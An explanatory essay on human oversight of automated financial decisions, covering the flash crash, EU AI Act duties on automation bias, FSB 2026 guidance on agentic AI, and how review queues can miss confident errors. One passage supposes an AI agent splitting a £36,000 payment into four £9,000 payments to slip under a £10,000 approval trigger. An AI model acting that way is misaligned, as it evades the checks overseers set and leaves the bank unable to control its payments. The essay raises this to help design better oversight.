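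The market hadn't fully recovered when trading resumed. The gap between buying and selling prices soon returned to normal, according to FIA, but there were far fewer orders close to the current price than before, so another large sale could still have moved the price sharply. The fund manager's program kept selling until 2:51, although prices were now rising.

The pause covered the futures but not individual shares. Finextra's *Flash in the pan?* describes how some shares and funds traded at absurd prices as buyers and sellers withdrew. CME wanted an end to "stub quotes", placeholder orders so far from the market price that a valuable share could sell for a penny. The exchanges later cancelled nearly 21,000 trades, according to PLANSPONSOR's *Regulators Release Flash Crash Probe Report*.

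Mary Schapiro, the SEC's chairman, told a Senate committee that month that the SEC was working with the exchanges on a pause for individual shares (Schapiro, 2010). This was her own testimony and did not report a commission vote. In the first version, a move of 10% or more within five minutes stopped trading in an S&P 500 share for five minutes. A share falling steadily by 9% every five minutes would have lost 31% of its value in 20 minutes without triggering the pause. A price band has a different weakness: it can hold back a justified fall. SEC staff planned to consider using bands and pauses together, according to the official text reproduced in Misunderstood Finance's *SEC CFTC issues report on May 6 2010* (2010). The band would prevent a sale at a penny, and the pause would give the market time to adjust to a real change in value.

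### What the rules require of people

The SEC's market access rule (Rule 15c3-5), which the SEC found Knight had broken, requires a broker that trades directly on an exchange to have controls that stop orders that exceed its financial limits or appear to be mistakes. The broker's chief executive must certify each year that the controls meet the rule, which makes a senior person responsible for them. However, a yearly review is too infrequent to catch errors such as a technician copying the wrong code the night before trading.

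In the EU, Delegated Regulation 2017/589 requires firms to monitor their algorithmic trading in real time and limits how long alerts can take to appear. Fast alerts help only if someone acts on them, and the staff on Citigroup's covering desk did not act on theirs.

The EU's AI Act will apply to the loan officer's work. It treats credit scoring as a high-risk use of AI, and the duties for such uses start on 2 December 2027. Article 14 requires suppliers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Suppliers must also enable overseers "to remain aware" of automation bias. According to *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025), the Act seems to be the first EU law to name a cognitive bias, and automation bias is the only one it names.

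Laux and Ruschemeier think it is awkward that the Act places this duty on the supplier. The supplier must make it possible for overseers to be aware of automation bias, but the bias occurs at the bank, where targets, training and workload affect how carefully the loan officer checks a score. Article 26 requires the bank to choose overseers with the necessary skills and competence, but the duty about automation bias falls on the supplier alone. That duty would also be hard to enforce, because proving that the officer relied too heavily on a score would require knowing what he should have decided, and nobody knows this for many loans.

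Awareness of automation bias may not change much either. In the European Commission's experiment, bankers and recruiters followed a discriminatory system as often as a fair one, despite a warning. Laux and Ruschemeier want the Act's technical standards to refer to current research on how people work with AI, and to hold both suppliers and users to account. A supplier might then have to show that officers using its screen catch more errors, which would be more useful than a warning about automation bias in its manual.

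Banks also have to check the models themselves. Under the 2011 US guidance SR 11-7, they rate a model's risk, validate the model before using it and monitor it afterwards. Kurshan, Balch and Byrd argue in *The Agentic Regulator* (2025) that this approach suits a fixed mathematical model better than generative AI, whose behaviour can vary and change. They think a single validation is inadequate and periodic reviews are too slow.

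### What regulators said in 2026

The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial authorities from 24 countries and jurisdictions, published a draft of its *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) on 10 June. The draft contained 12 practices for banks and other financial firms. In its announcement, the FSB (2026) strongly encouraged boards and senior managers to consult them, but said they were not an international standard.

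The draft was sceptical about having people approve every decision made by AI agents. An agent may take hundreds of steps towards a goal and go wrong at any of them. If it takes 300 steps and has a one in 1,000 chance of an error at each, it has a 26% chance of making at least one error (1 − 0.999³⁰⁰). Someone who checks only the result may miss an error, but checking all 300 steps takes so long that using the agent saves little time.

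The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* reports that the draft described six models of oversight. In the most hands-on model, people approve every rule before the system can use it. For agents, the FSB favoured "human-in-command", in which people decide how much an agent may do and set limits on its behaviour. It also expected firms to need AI systems that watch the agents and alert people when something goes wrong.

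The FSB put more emphasis on human oversight in its final version of 15 October. It now considers more intensive oversight critical for higher-risk uses, according to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*, and tells firms to set clear triggers for when an agent must ask for approval. InfoCom's *Ανθρώπινη έγκριση βάσει κινδύνου προτείνει το FSB για τους AI agents* (2026) reports that the amount of oversight should also depend on how independent, complex and explainable the system is.

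The FSB also withdrew its advice to treat AI as "synthetic employees", and now warns that agents may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. This makes triggers harder to write. Suppose a bank requires approval for any payment above £10,000 and tells an agent to settle a £36,000 invoice as quickly as possible. The agent could make four payments of £9,000, none of which would need approval. A trigger based on the day's total to each supplier would catch this. The bank would need to keep checking its triggers, because an agent's behaviour can change when it gets new tools or instructions (FSB, quoted in PYMNTS, *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation*, 2026).

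Officials from the Bank of England and the FSB had expressed similar doubts in May. According to Risk.net's *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, they considered reviewing individual outputs an inadequate way to manage the risks of generative AI and thought firms should make someone responsible for the whole process. That person could notice that a queue was too long or a model had changed but, like the analyst with the totals, wouldn't see the landlord in an individual file.

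### Whether reviewing individual cases is worth keeping

Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, argues more generally against relying on people to review an algorithm's decisions. Green examined 41 laws, guidelines and other documents about human oversight in government, and concluded from existing research that people can't reliably do what these policies ask of them. Green argues that the policies also create a false sense of security, which lets an agency adopt a faulty algorithm because a person has the final say, and then blame that person when something goes wrong.

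A bank could likewise buy a mediocre credit model and defend the purchase by saying that a loan officer reviews every refusal. If the officer corrects hardly any of the model's mistakes, he mainly serves to take the blame for them.

Under Green's proposal, a government agency could use an algorithm only after justifying it in writing, with evidence that any planned human oversight works, and then getting public approval. Green opposes both leaving government decisions to algorithms and abandoning algorithms altogether. A private bank has no obvious equivalent of a public vote, though its board or its regulator could demand the evidence.

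That evidence could be fairly simple. Suppose a credit system makes 20 mistakes in 1,000 decisions on its own. In a trial, a loan officer corrects seven of them but changes three correct decisions into wrong ones. That leaves 16 mistakes, and the bank can compare the benefit of four fewer mistakes with the cost of his time. If he instead corrected three mistakes and added five, the bank would do better without his review, at least in its present form.

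A trial like this is also fairer to overseers than Green's general conclusion about them. Human review can be worthwhile when reviewers have information the model lacks, as the lenders in the trade-credit experiment probably did, but a bank shouldn't assume its own reviewers have that advantage.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the EU's privacy authority for its own institutions, places more hope in improving the conditions of review. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), it calls oversight meaningful only if human involvement improves the system's decisions. Reviewers need enough time, a screen that helps them intervene, and the authority to disagree. They may hesitate to override a system because they fear the consequences if the system turns out to be right. A bank could reduce this fear by judging overrides by whether they were reasonable at the time,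 rather than by how the case turned out.

The EDPS gives an example of oversight without authority. In 2020, England's exam regulator used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. The regulator had an external advisory group, but the group had no power to change how the algorithm was used, so more information would not have helped its members much.

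The EDPS's recommendation that systems give a clear rationale for each decision has weaker support. In several experiments, written rationales made people more likely to follow advice without improving their decisions. The EDPS also suggests that where people rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the organisation should treat the system as if it were making the decisions itself. This seems a useful precaution. A bank that did this would test its credit model as though no loan officer were there to correct it.

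*Illusion of Control* goes further and proposes replacing much case-by-case review with automatic safeguards. These include circuit breakers that adapt to conditions, constraints that a firm approves before a model runs, and AI systems that monitor themselves and send only "genuinely ambiguous" cases to people. Kurshan and colleagues propose a similar system in which control programs act within milliseconds, and the firm, its regulators and independent auditors run further layers. They keep human review for some decisions, partly because certain lending and anti-money-laundering rules require it.

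The case for automatic limits is strongest where events move too fast for anyone to follow. *Illusion of Control* cites the flash crash in support, but a program without a price limit helped cause the crash, so it is also a warning about automation. CME's pause had a narrow purpose that its designers could work out in advance. It would be much harder to write a rule for whether an electrician should lose her loan over two months of low income.

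Leaving consequential decisions to a person has its own problems when an AI agent does most of the work. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026) argues that overseeing an agent is neither easy nor natural. It criticises OpenAI's assurance that users of its ChatGPT agent are "always in control", which is based on the agent asking permission before it does anything consequential. Someone asked to approve a payment may not know what the agent did beforehand, or whether it should have asked about something earlier.

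### When the system chooses the cases

Sending only doubtful cases to people could make much better use of their time. Suppose a bank's fraud system makes 10,000 payment decisions a day and gets 100 wrong, and a reviewer can check 400. If the bank picked the 400 at random, about four would be wrong. If it picked the 400 least certain decisions, perhaps 40 would be. A reviewer who recognised 60% of the errors she saw would then catch 24 a day instead of two or three.

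However, she would never see the other 60, because the system processed those payments with high confidence and didn't send them to her. Now suppose a faulty update adds 200 mistakes a day, all made with high confidence.

| Each day | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions | 100 | 300 |
| Wrong decisions the reviewer sees | 40 | 40 |
| Wrong decisions she catches | 24 | 24 |
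| Wrong decisions nobody reviews | 60 | 260 |

The reviewer's queue is the same length, the cases look much as they did before, and she catches as many errors as ever. A manager who looked only at her results would also think everything was fine.

The EDPS warns against assuming that a system will hand over unusual cases. Systems often can't assess the limits of their own abilities, and one that does detect uncertainty may have no way to pass the case to a person. The EDPS describes Babylon Health's symptom checker, which the British health service used to advise patients. According to England's care regulator, the checker sometimes failed to detect serious conditions such as heart attacks. If such a tool wrongly reassures patients, they may never see a doctor who could correct the mistake.

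The bank should therefore have someone examine some payments that the system didn't choose. Suppose the reviewer uses 50 of her 400 daily reviews for payments drawn at random from the other 9,600. In a five-day week, a full investigation of these 250 payments would find about two errors before the update and about seven after it. The numbers would vary by chance, but a jump of this size would be a good reason to look more closely. Opening the full files for the 50 payments would take her about 75 minutes a day, and the bank might discover some errors only when a customer complained.

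She would miss about three errors a day that she would otherwise have caught in the 50 doubtful cases she no longer reviewed, or fewer if the bank chose the 50 the system was least doubtful about. That is a small loss if it helps the bank discover 200 extra errors a day.

A second AI system could monitor more payments than the reviewer, but it would need different information from the first system to be much help. If both systems relied on the same faulty device records, they might misjudge the same payments with high confidence.

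Choosing the cases may also change how the reviewer works. About 10% of the decisions in her queue are wrong, compared with 1% of all decisions, so she could easily form too low an opinion of the system. Depending on how many cases the system sends, she may have too much to check or too little to do, both problems that Hallsworth describes. She would also get less practice with ordinary payments. In an opinion on AI that Laux and Ruschemeier quote, the European Parliament warned that people who supervise automated systems can miss chances to gain experience and improve their skills.

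The system may also influence her view of a case after sending it to her. If the customer's new phone lowered the system's confidence, its summary will probably mention the phone. She may then ring the customer, confirm the purchase and release the payment without looking at the payee. The bank could let her write down what she wants to check before showing her why the system's confidence was low.

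Customers can also bring cases to the bank's attention, including ones where the system was completely confident. The electrician knows about her broken wrist and has good reason to ask for a review. But the EDPS points out that people don't always know that an automated system made a decision about them, and someone who doesn't know may accept the refusal and apply elsewhere.
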